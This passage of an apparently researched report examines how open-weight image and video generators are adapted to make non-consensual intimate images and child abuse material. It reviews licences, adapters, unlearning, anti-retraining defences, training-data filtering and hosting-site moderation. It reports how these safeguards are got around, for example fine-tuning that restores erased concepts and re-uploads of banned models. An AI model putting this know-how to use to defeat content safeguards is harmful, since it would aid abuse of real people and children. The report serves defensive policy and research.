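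A licence has a similar weakness. To enforce one, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the person and take action. If somebody makes fake nudes on a private computer and keeps them there, the developer never discovers the breach. If the pictures do surface, they may not show which model made them. The developer has no account to close, and withdrawing permission does not stop the copy from working.

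Licence terms can matter more against a business that runs a nudify tool, because it needs a public website and usually a way to take payment. But a ban in a licence is a poor guide to how people use a model. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits NCII in two sections, and the model still had the largest share of explicit discussion in Kamachee and colleagues' search of Reddit, though some of the use discussed may have been lawful.

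### How few numbers an adapter needs

Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove than a filter, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and adapters make this cheap. An adapter leaves a layer's original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

W′ is the table that the altered model uses. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank.

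If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds 1,048,576 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds only 16,384, one sixty-fourth as many. At two bytes per number, the adapter for this layer takes up 32 kilobytes and the layer itself 2 megabytes.

These few numbers can still alter every weight in the layer. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. The amount added to the weight in row 3, column 5 is the third number of B times the fifth number of A, and the other weights follow the same rule. So 2,048 numbers change more than a million weights, though only in a very regular pattern. Rank 8 adds up eight such patterns. This is often enough, because the base model can already draw light, skin and fabric, and the adapter only has to redirect those abilities.

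Adapters bring the same saving whatever the pictures show. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that cheap adapters and simple software let amateurs and hobbyists adapt models for creative purposes. Civitai counted 446,000 adapters trained on its site in 2024. Some researchers want hosting sites to screen adapters because offenders exchange them too.

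A developer could in principle make a model that nobody can adapt at all, but this would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights, because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to block particular abilities while leaving the rest of the model adaptable.

### Unlearning, and why suppressed abilities return

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights to suppress something it has learned. One approach trains the model further until it responds to a forbidden prompt as if it had been given no prompt. Another uses a formula to edit the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. A third trains the model to do badly on examples of forbidden content. All of these take far less computation than training a new model on cleaner data.

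Nudity is especially hard to unlearn because it is closely tied to how a model draws people. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports tests of a method on the video generator Wan 2.2. Even before anyone had tampered with the model, nudity still appeared in 11.1 per cent of the test generations. It appeared in 18.6 per cent with an earlier unlearning method, and in about half with two methods that steer the model without changing its weights.

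A model that no longer draws something on request may still be able to draw it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it still knows, from removal, where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all. They applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten kinds of object and three art styles, then searched systematically for other inputs that would bring the concepts back. The table shows three of the methods.

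| Unlearning method | Concept appears with an ordinary prompt | Concept appears after a search for other inputs | Unrelated things drawn recognisably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified concept editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All three methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. The search shows that unified concept editing mostly cut the link between the word and the model's ability to draw the concept, leaving the ability in place. Gradient ascent removed far more, but the model then drew unrelated things recognisably only about half the time. Few people would want to use such a model, and a developer who released it would probably lose users to competitors. Some methods also passed one test but failed another, so passing a single test is weak evidence that the ability has been removed.

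Fine-tuning can restore an ability that was removed from a model, even when nobody intends it to. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) made Stable Diffusion 1.4 unlearn the faces of 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned it only on pictures of other celebrities. With one widely used unlearning method, a face classifier recognised the forgotten celebrities in 14 per cent of generated pictures before the fine-tuning and 95 per cent after it. With another, the rate rose from zero to 69 per cent. Several methods gave similar results when the researchers tried to suppress violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, but they did not test sexual content.

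This probably happens because a model does not store each face separately. The weights used to draw one person's eyes are also used to draw everyone else's, so training on other people changes some of the same weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved for a simplified diffusion model that some of the unlearned content always returns if the new training overlaps at all with the directions in which unlearning moved the weights.

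For example, suppose unlearning moved the weights ten units in one direction. Each step of later training moves them one unit, and a twentieth of that movement reverses the original change. After 200 steps, the weights have moved back ten units, and the suppression along that direction is gone. Real training is less regular, but a small overlap can add up in the same way.

The result for unified concept editing barely changed in the celebrity test, going from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, but the method did worst in Lu and colleagues' search. It had also suppressed little of the violent and hateful content, with 65 per cent of the test pictures still unsafe before any fine-tuning. A method can therefore survive innocent retraining and still be easy to get around, so developers have to test for both to know whether unlearning has worked.

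Researchers are trying to make unlearning last longer. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that some parts of a model hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning, and that after unlearning these parts tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. Their method places the suppression in other parts of the model, and they report that it holds up better under several kinds of fine-tuning. However, it is designed for users who train the model on something unrelated, whereas an offender would train it on the forbidden content itself. Other new work, such as *TEA* (2026), presents unlearning methods that are meant to withstand hostile prompts but leaves attackers who change the weights out of scope. That is reasonable for a model behind a commercial service, but it omits the most important threat to an open-weight model.

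### Models built to resist retraining

A more ambitious defence prepares the weights so that later training on forbidden pictures works poorly. Researchers have tested two such defences against fine-tuning on explicit pictures.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) protected Stable Diffusion 1.5 by alternating between two kinds of training. One uses harmless pictures and keeps the model good at drawing them. The other uses explicit pictures, increasing the model's error on them and pushing the signals inside the network towards random noise.

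The noise is there because a high error alone can hide an ability without removing it. If a defence spoils only the final output, the earlier layers may still hold most of the model's information about explicit pictures, and a little training can reconnect it to the output. Scrambling the earlier layers leaves less to reconnect, because the last layer can't contain more information about the input than the earlier layers pass on.

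Abdalla and colleagues split 40 explicit pictures between the defence and the attack. They fine-tuned the protected model on the attack pictures for 2,500 steps, adjusting its weights in each step based on a small batch of pictures. The model still produced noise or failed images, although it could learn harmless subjects. A model protected only by ordinary unlearning relearned explicit content quickly. An older defence also blocked this relearning, but left the model poor at learning anything.

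The published results end at 2,500 steps, so this test doesn't show when the defence would break. The results for art styles suggest that it weakens gradually. A model protected against Van Gogh's style produced nothing like it for about 600 steps, then began to copy the training pictures, though it couldn't apply the style to a new subject. The assumed attacker also had only a handful of pictures and a standard fine-tuning method.

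Abdalla and colleagues admit that more sophisticated methods might get around their defence, that it may spoil harmless pictures that resemble forbidden ones, and that it protects against only one concept at a time. They also found, but can't yet explain, that an extra 1,000 steps of training on a harmless scene made the protected model more resistant to explicit retraining. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the opposite with ordinary unlearning.

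Patronus assumes a stronger attacker, who has the weights, knows how the defence works and tries different training settings. Li and colleagues built it for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It moves the picture check into the model's last component, which turns the cleaned grid into a full-size picture. Retraining teaches this component to return a blank when the grid contains something explicit. A user can't simply remove the component, because the model can't produce a picture without it.

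The second part of Patronus protects these changes by simulating the attack. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on explicit pictures for a few steps, using random settings. It then measures how well the copy produces such pictures and adjusts the original so that the same training would be less effective. It repeats this many times, mixing in harmless pictures to keep the model useful.

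On harmless prompts, the protected model did about as well as the original. In the retraining tests, two earlier defences failed within 20 iterations on 200 explicit pictures. Patronus resisted attackers who had fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 iterations. Beyond those limits, the protected model began to produce explicit images some of the time. Li and colleagues describe the limits as ten times the data and 25 times the computation that defeated the earlier defences. They concede that nothing can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could discard the protected weights and train a model from scratch.

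An attack of 500 iterations is still small, since Abdalla and colleagues ran five times as many on a single graphics card. The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks used different amounts of data and different settings. Both defences were tested mainly by their designers. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested four other defences of this kind, though not on sexual content. It found that protection weakened, and sometimes vanished, when the attacker differed from the one the defender had planned for.

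Making safeguards harder to remove also deters fewer people with open-weight models than it would on a commercial service. Each ChatGPT user has to get past the filters himself, whereas one skilled person can retrain an open-weight model and share the result as a file that everyone else can use. Patronus would make that first person's work harder, but would not stop others from downloading the adapter afterwards. The added difficulty is more effective if hosting sites refuse to distribute such files.

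Both defences also need examples of what the model should never learn, and a developer can't lawfully collect CSAM for this purpose. A developer could train the defence on adult pornography and hope that it also works against CSAM, but neither group tested this.

Even so, these defences improve on earlier ones. If a new model resisted casual retraining, some people would give up, and others would fall back on older models that produce less convincing images. Both research groups worked with versions of Stable Diffusion whose unprotected weights have been available for years, so they have shown only that the technique can work. It would have to be applied to a new model before its first release to make much practical difference.

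### What developers of open video models disclose

Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards in the technical reports and licences of the ten open-weight video model families they studied. They also wrote to the developers, but only the CogVideoX developers replied. The table counts the safeguards that developers had published.

| Measure against sexual misuse | Model families that mention it |
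|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 1 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning for safety, unlearning or resistance to retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of whether the model can make sexual content | 1 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after harmful fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The only published mention of filtering is one sentence about Wan, a leading model for making explicit videos. Alibaba didn't explain how it filtered the data, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or whether users later taught the model what the filter had kept out. Only the report on Cosmos describes tests for sexual content. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some filtering and testing, but not what kind.

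Developers may have done more than they published, and Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, although several of the developers work mainly in other languages. It is also safer for a company not to publish weak results, because doing so invites criticism that its competitors avoid. Still, the most common measure in the table is a ban in the licence, which is also the easiest for a private user to ignore.

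The lack of testing after fine-tuning is the most serious gap. Sending prompts to the original model is a fair test of a closed service, but much of the abuse of open-weight models comes from altered versions, so their tests have to include alteration. Releasing a model in stages would also help. A developer could first offer it through a service, see what people try to do with it, and correct the model before publishing the weights.

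A developer could run such tests with lawful pictures of adults, so the legal ban on making CSAM for testing doesn't explain why nobody reports them. Abdalla and colleagues needed only 40 pictures.

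## Does removing sexual images or children from the training data help?

Concept filtering means removing every picture of some kind, such as sexual pictures or pictures of children, from the training data so that the model does not learn to draw it. Because this changes the model's weights, it affects everyone who downloads them. After Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2, people rarely used that model to make explicit pictures. But when researchers filtered children out of the data for their own small models, about a dozen attempts were still enough to get a picture of a child.

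### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the web. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it largely with software, so it included pornography. Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on the English-language part, about 2.3 billion pictures.

Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the collection also contained abuse images. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected cases and confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The true number is probably higher because, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the team looked for hashes of known images and checked only part of the collection.

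The Stanford team urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, Fortune (2023) reported, and Thiel wanted reputable sites to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion. LAION published a cleaned version of its list in August 2024, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one.

Even 3,000 pictures would be only about one in two million. Removing them is right for the sake of the children they show, but it doesn't stop a model from producing new abuse images, because models can combine things they learned separately. To prevent that, a developer also has to remove sexual pictures, pictures of children, or both.

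### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, to remove sexual pictures. It used LAION's detector to score how likely each picture was to be explicit, and left out those with high scores. The model's documentation describes this as a partial measure, and researchers later got the model to produce explicit pictures.

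Many users were angry. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, replied that users could add explicit content themselves by fine-tuning. He also said that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both explicit pictures and pictures of children.

The next major version, SDXL, came out in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit pictures, but the SDXL technical report gives no details about this. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of image generators usually disclose little about their training data.

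To see how people used the three generations, Kamachee and colleagues counted the customised models on Civitai that were tagged as explicit. They also give the ratio of explicit to harmless models, which lets readers calculate the number of harmless ones.

| Generation | Sexual content in the training data | Explicit models | Harmless models (calculated) | Explicit models per 100 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
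| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | about 930 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 69 |

Searches for explicit pictures on the same site gave a similar result. Three searches found 128 pictures in total for version 2, compared with at least 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL.

### Was the filter responsible?

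Version 1 has 199 times as many explicit models as version 2, but it also has about 81 times as many harmless ones. Most of the difference therefore comes from version 2 being less popular for every purpose. If version 2 had the same ratio of explicit to harmless models as version 1, it would have about 456 explicit models. It has 186, which is 59 per cent fewer.

Version 2 had other drawbacks. It could no longer produce photorealistic celebrities or imitate certain artists, according to Artnet News. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, so people had to relearn how to write prompts, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Poor image quality is less likely to have put users off, since Meyer (2022) found the new images larger and noticeably better in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*.

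However, the filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that people abandoned version 2 because it could not make explicit content. People who wanted such content may also have built harmless tools, and others may have stayed with version 1 because most of the tools were there. The filter's effect on the number of explicit models probably lies between the 59 per cent reduction and the 199-fold one, and these counts cannot narrow the range.

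SDXL supports the argument less than it seems to, because the evidence that Stability AI trained it on explicit images is largely that people use it to make such images. Citing that use as proof that explicit training data leads to explicit use would be circular.

### A controlled experiment

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, avoided these problems by training the same image generator several times and changing only the training data. They started with about 8 million pictures, of which a classifier had flagged 1.2 per cent as unsafe. The nine unsafe categories included violence and weapons as well as nudity and sexual content. For one version they removed every flagged picture, and for two others they raised the unsafe share by repeating flagged pictures.

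Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. The table shows the percentage of all pictures that the classifier put in each category.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe pictures of any kind | Nudity | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
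| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Full filtering reduced nudity by about 40 per cent and sexual content by about 25 per cent compared with the original data, with no measurable effect on picture quality. With harmless prompts, every model produced about 1 per cent unsafe pictures, so the filter made a difference only when someone was trying to get forbidden content.

The filtered model still produced many unsafe pictures. Some unsafe material might have slipped past the classifier, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training using only pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe. The rate only fell to 13.6 per cent. They suspect that the model combines individually harmless parts into unsafe scenes, as other models combine blond hair and glasses. With a text encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the rate was 9.6 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent with a similar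 standard encoder. Filtering therefore works better when combined with other measures.

Later training also reduced the filter's benefit. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, while the rate for the model trained on the original data rose from 20.6 to 26.6 per cent. The filter's advantage shrank from about 4 percentage points to 1.3, although the fine-tuning was not meant to undo the filtering. One possible reason is that the extra training made both models better at drawing in general.

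Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and most of the training pictures in the experiment were themselves AI-generated. When the team trained a filtered model on 1.5 million real pictures, the unsafe rate rose to 23.1 per cent. The experiment excluded illegal material. The experiment still supports the view that the filter contributed to version 2's low explicit use, because it changed only the data.

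### Removing children instead

Filtering sexual images out of the training data leaves a model able to generate images of children. The organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human have recommended removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their guidance. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the leading security conference IEEE S&P 2026, was the first study to test whether removing children works.

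They chose to remove children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including those in drawings and in pictures that show only part of a body. An earlier team had removed all people, including adults, and then could not get its model to draw people. Few customers would want an image generator that cannot do this.

Developers must find the pictures of children before they can remove them from the training data. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods on hand-labelled pictures. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some answered questions about the picture, and others looked for clues in the caption. The best caption method found 59 per cent of the pictures with children, and the best image method found 88 per cent. A combination of the two kinds found the most, 93.9 per cent.

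That combination also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. Because such pictures are much more common than pictures of children, only about a third of the flagged pictures showed a child. A developer who deleted everything flagged would mostly be deleting harmless pictures of other things.

A detection rate of 94 per cent would still miss many pictures of children in a very large collection. In the varied collection used for the test, about 7 per cent of pictures showed a child. If the same is true of the 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION's collection, about 161 million show children.

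| Share of children's pictures that the filter finds | Pictures of children left in the training data |
|---|---|
| 93.9% | about 9.8 million |
| 99% | about 1.6 million |
| 99.9% | about 161,000 |

Checking the pictures by hand would be extremely expensive at this scale, and even automatic checking is slow. Creţu and colleagues estimate that automatically labelling a collection of this size, one picture at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Splitting the work among many computers would shorten that time, but the computers cost money.

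### A game between attacker and developer

To measure how much protection the filter gives, Creţu and colleagues describe misuse as a game, as cryptographers do when they test a code. The attacker decides whether and how to alter the model, then chooses his prompts, and the model generates a picture. The attacker wins if a judge decides that the picture is what he wanted, which may include a realistic style or the face of a particular child.

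The attacker's total time is the time he spends altering the model, plus the time per picture multiplied by the number of pictures he needs for a good chance of success. A developer might call a model secure if the total came to 20 years, for example. With a closed model, the defence must make the number of attempts needed enormous. With an open-weight model, it must also make altering the model about as much work as training a new one from scratch.

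The researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material, because glasses also change how a person looks but are harmless. They trained small models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1 on two collections, one of 2.3 million varied pictures and one of 34 million pictures with faces. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the pictures left after filtering. Human raters then judged the results.

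The table gives the number of attempts needed with the filtered models for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and the implied success rate per attempt.

| Training pictures | How the researchers chose prompts | Attempts needed | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied collection | From a fixed list | 12 | 22–24% |
| Varied collection | Automated search | 9 | 28–31% |
| Face collection | From a fixed list | 9 | 28–31% |
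| Face collection | Automated search | 7 | 35–39% |

These numbers are only a little higher than those for the unfiltered models. They understate the work in the automated search rows, because each search generated many pictures before selecting one. Even so, a dozen attempts that take seconds each wouldn't put anyone off for long.

The filter did change how old the children in the images looked, which counting attempts alone would not show. Raters put their average age at 7 or 8 for unfiltered models and about 14 or 15 for filtered models, though a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

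### What further training undoes

Creţu and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour. The model trained on varied pictures then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on faces needed no extra attempts. Most of the difference in apparent age also disappeared, leaving about three years. An offender with an open-weight model could do this without possessing any illegal pictures.

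The researchers also taught filtered and unfiltered models the faces of three child actors. The filter made no significant difference to whether the models could show these children wearing glasses. The test used only five raters and a small number of pictures, so it could have missed a modest effect. The result is still worrying because offenders often want a likeness of a real child.

These results could be due to images the filter missed, so Creţu and colleagues also tested what a perfect filter would achieve. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 out of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

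Perfect filtering could therefore be useful for a closed model, at least when users can't easily describe the filtered concept in other words. It did not protect an open-weight model from someone willing to train it further. Methods that make weights resist retraining might help, but so far they have withstood only limited attacks.

The exact numbers probably don't apply to CSAM, because glasses are common and easy to draw, while abuse imagery is more complex. The filter had also left about 9,800 pictures of children in the varied collection and 519,000 in the face collection. Some of these presumably showed children with glasses, so the models may not always have had to combine two separate ideas. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers expect the task to be easier for larger ones.

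### Damage to harmless pictures

Many pictures of other things include children, so removing those pictures also removes examples of those things. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for pictures of playgrounds, women and mothers. The filtered model trained on the face collection was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in that collection showed children. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the face-trained model's pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs.

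The usual automatic score for picture quality hardly reflected these changes because it averages over many subjects. A developer who relied on it could unknowingly release a model that draws worse playgrounds. A filter with fewer false alarms solved two of the problems in the face-trained model but caused new ones in the other model, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

Friedrich and colleagues also found no loss of quality when they removed unsafe pictures, and they too relied mainly on general scores. Their result is more plausible because they removed only 1.2 per cent of the data, whereas filtering out pictures of children removed about 27 per cent.

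### Why the two results are compatible

The Civitai counts measure what people chose to use when they had alternatives. Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, which was free and already had thousands of add-ons. Mostaque was right that users could retrain version 2 on explicit pictures, but few had a reason to. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can do with the filtered model, which can be easy to retrain even if very few people want to retrain it.

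The filters also differed, since Stability AI removed sexual images and Creţu and colleagues removed images of children. Removing sexual images seems the better choice for a general image generator, because it keeps family photos in the training data and makes fake nudes of adults harder to produce, which removing images of children does not do.

How much a filter helps in future depends on what else people can download. Offenders could easily avoid version 2 because version 1 was nearly as good. If a new filtered model were far better than every unfiltered one, they would have a much stronger reason to retrain it. The counts and experiments can't show how many would do so.

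For a closed model, filtering is useful as one layer among several, because a user who needs 12 attempts instead of a few gives the company more chances to notice him. Creţu and colleagues did not test filtering in combination with prompt checks and bans, and they list this as a question for further study.

### Can partial cleaning guarantee anything?

Kale and colleagues name as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9 per cent of the dangerous pictures would ensure that a model cannot produce CSAM. Nobody currently knows of a threshold below which a model is safe.

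Some research suggests that such thresholds exist for narrower subjects. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) compared how often celebrities and artists appeared in the training data with how well Stable Diffusion imitated them. Recognisable imitation began at roughly 200 to 600 pictures of a face or style. A filter that found 99.9 per cent of the pictures of children would leave about 161,000, hundreds of times that many. But "child" is a much broader category than one person's face, and a model may need a different number of examples to learn it.

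The share of unsafe pictures left in the training data may matter more than their number. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on 1 million pictures, including 12,000 unsafe ones, did about as badly as a model trained on 8 million, including 96,000 unsafe ones. When all 96,000 were in the smaller collection, the rate of unsafe outputs rose to 26.2 per cent. Each model saw the same total number of pictures during training, with repeats, so models with the same share of unsafe pictures saw them equally often.

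The 9.8 million missed pictures of children make up only about 0.4 per cent of the original collection, but in a separate comparison even small shares of flagged pictures had a large effect. The unsafe rate was 15.6 per cent with no flagged pictures in the training data, 18.4 per cent when they made up 0.6 per cent, and 20.0 per cent when they made up 1.2 per cent. Halving the share from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent therefore removed only a little over a third of the increase caused by the flagged pictures. The middle figure comes from a single training run, so the exact fraction is uncertain, but it suggests that removing the last few flagged pictures may lower the unsafe rate more than removing the same number earlier.

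Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures of children help a model to draw children. Work on better detection could then concentrate on those pictures. A picture of a distant child on a beach may contribute little, so a filter that missed it might do no harm.

Testing the finished model can't provide that guarantee either, because nobody can try every prompt with every starting noise. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a filtered model, about 40 per cent of the prompts produced an unsafe picture on some runs and a safe one on others. If a tester generated 10,000 pictures and found nothing forbidden, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million pictures made with similar prompts would include about 300 forbidden ones.

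## Can hosting sites find and remove models made for abuse?

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, but most people who use an altered model download it from a hosting site such as Civitai or Hugging Face. Hugging Face had about three million AI models of all kinds in July 2026, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). Many people adapt image generators, but a few sites distribute most of the results, so Kamachee and colleagues regard these sites and the original developers as the bottlenecks in the supply of tools for making NCII.

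Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so removal helps most when the site identifies the file early and no other site hosts it.

### Nearly 24,000 models on eight sites

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models that their makers advertise for purposes the sites forbid or restrict. They drew up 99 search words from the rules of seven sites (the eighth, an archive, publishes none), and the searches returned 42,906 files. They then used GPT-5 to classify each file from its title, tags, description and sample pictures. It classified 28,948 of the files as models that make pictures from text, and 23,947 of these as advertising a forbidden or restricted use. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 12 per cent of the harmful labels GPT-5 had assigned were wrong, and that it had missed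 about 6 per cent of the labels it should have assigned.

The total is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every version and copy separately and includes a model if even one of the seven sites restricts its purpose. The table shows some of the categories, and a model can appear in more than one row.

| What the model's page advertises | Models | Share of total | Sites that restrict it |
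|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% | 5 of 7 |
| Likenesses of real people, deepfakes | 935 | 3.9% | 7 of 7 |
| Explicit anatomy and fetishes | 9,623 | 40.2% | 4 of 7 |
| Sexualised poses and props | 17,499 | 73.1% | 3 of 7 |
| Copyright and trademark infringement | 9,065 | 37.9% | 7 of 7 |

Most of the sites allow the largest category, and much of it is presumably lawful adult material. The first two rows come closest to CSAM and NCII, and together they contain at most 2,040 models, or 8.5 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues don't separate photorealistic pictures from drawings in the first row. The true numbers could be much higher, because a keyword search misses any model whose maker avoids the telltale words.

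About 95 per cent of the models are adapters. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models and had another AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.42 on the subjects they were made for, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose models they were built on. The small gap suggests that much of the harmful ability was already in the base models.

### Copies that outlast a ban

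Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large number of its models appeared on the archive site. Archive entries from that day make up nearly half of the study's entries for April across all eight sites. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. The new rules apparently prompted people to save copies but did not discourage them from uploading more.

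Sites often copy models from each other. About 41 per cent of the models in the study were such copies, including all 8,318 on the archive. Civitai had removed 997 of those (12 per cent), but anyone could still get them through the archive.

The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Four fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content, and users are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does. But a moderation team could review 424 accounts by hand.

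Some makers earn money from their models, and many model pages link to sites where the maker sells pictures, fuller versions of a model, or custom training. One group of 668 models, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, led to a shared order form and a record of 914 completed commissions. Two companies that run models for other developers offered 3,930 of the models through their own services, so their customers did not need to download anything. These companies could screen the models they offer, and payment firms could refuse to serve the sellers.

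### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Payment firms had already forced Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. At the same time, the site made pictures of real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 customers could no longer pay by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

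That month Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban also covered models with harmless uses, such as putting an actor in a superhero costume, but it meant that Civitai did not have to guess what each user would do with a likeness. An adapter trained on ordinary portraits contains nothing sexual, but a user can make NCII by combining it with a model that draws explicit scenes.

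Users then worked together to save over 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, and according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, some of its executives had publicly called for an end to deepfake pornography the year before. Kamachee and colleagues report that the company nevertheless left some models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and that others were still available after the removals. Some showed celebrities who were minors in the source pictures.

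A keyword search can miss many models like these 5,000. In data updated to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 621 harmful models of any kind on Hugging Face. The company may have deleted most of the 5,000 by then, but the search probably also missed some because they had no descriptions.

Nobody has measured whether fewer people made NCII after the ban. The ban probably helped somewhat, because Civitai had offered search, sample pictures and a generator, and a file in an unlabelled collection comes with none of these. A determined person could still find the copies, but there were fewer replacement sites to choose from after Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

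### Tools that people use in the browser

Hugging Face also hosts small apps called Spaces, which let visitors use a model in a web browser. In June 2026 AI Forensics, the non-profit that had examined Grok, tested the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that it could assess. It uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked each app, in plain words, to undress her. Seven complied, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

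The researchers then set up a decoy, an image-editing Space that recorded requests but never produced a picture. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the decoy received 1,081 requests within a week, although nothing on its page advertised sexual uses. About 73 per cent of the requests were sexual, and 6.7 per cent of those, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. The number of people was probably smaller, since some may have tried again when no picture appeared. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their output.

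This failure is easier to fix than the others. Visitors to a Space don't control the program, so Hugging Face could require the same checks on prompts and pictures that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making non-consensual intimate images, which suggests that Hugging Face could have found them too.

The audit brought political pressure within days. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked in a letter what the company was doing, "if anything", to protect women and children. Doubts about its enforcement go beyond sexual content. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker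 (2026) found in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted thousands of others without their safeguards.

### Why a site can't simply test for CSAM

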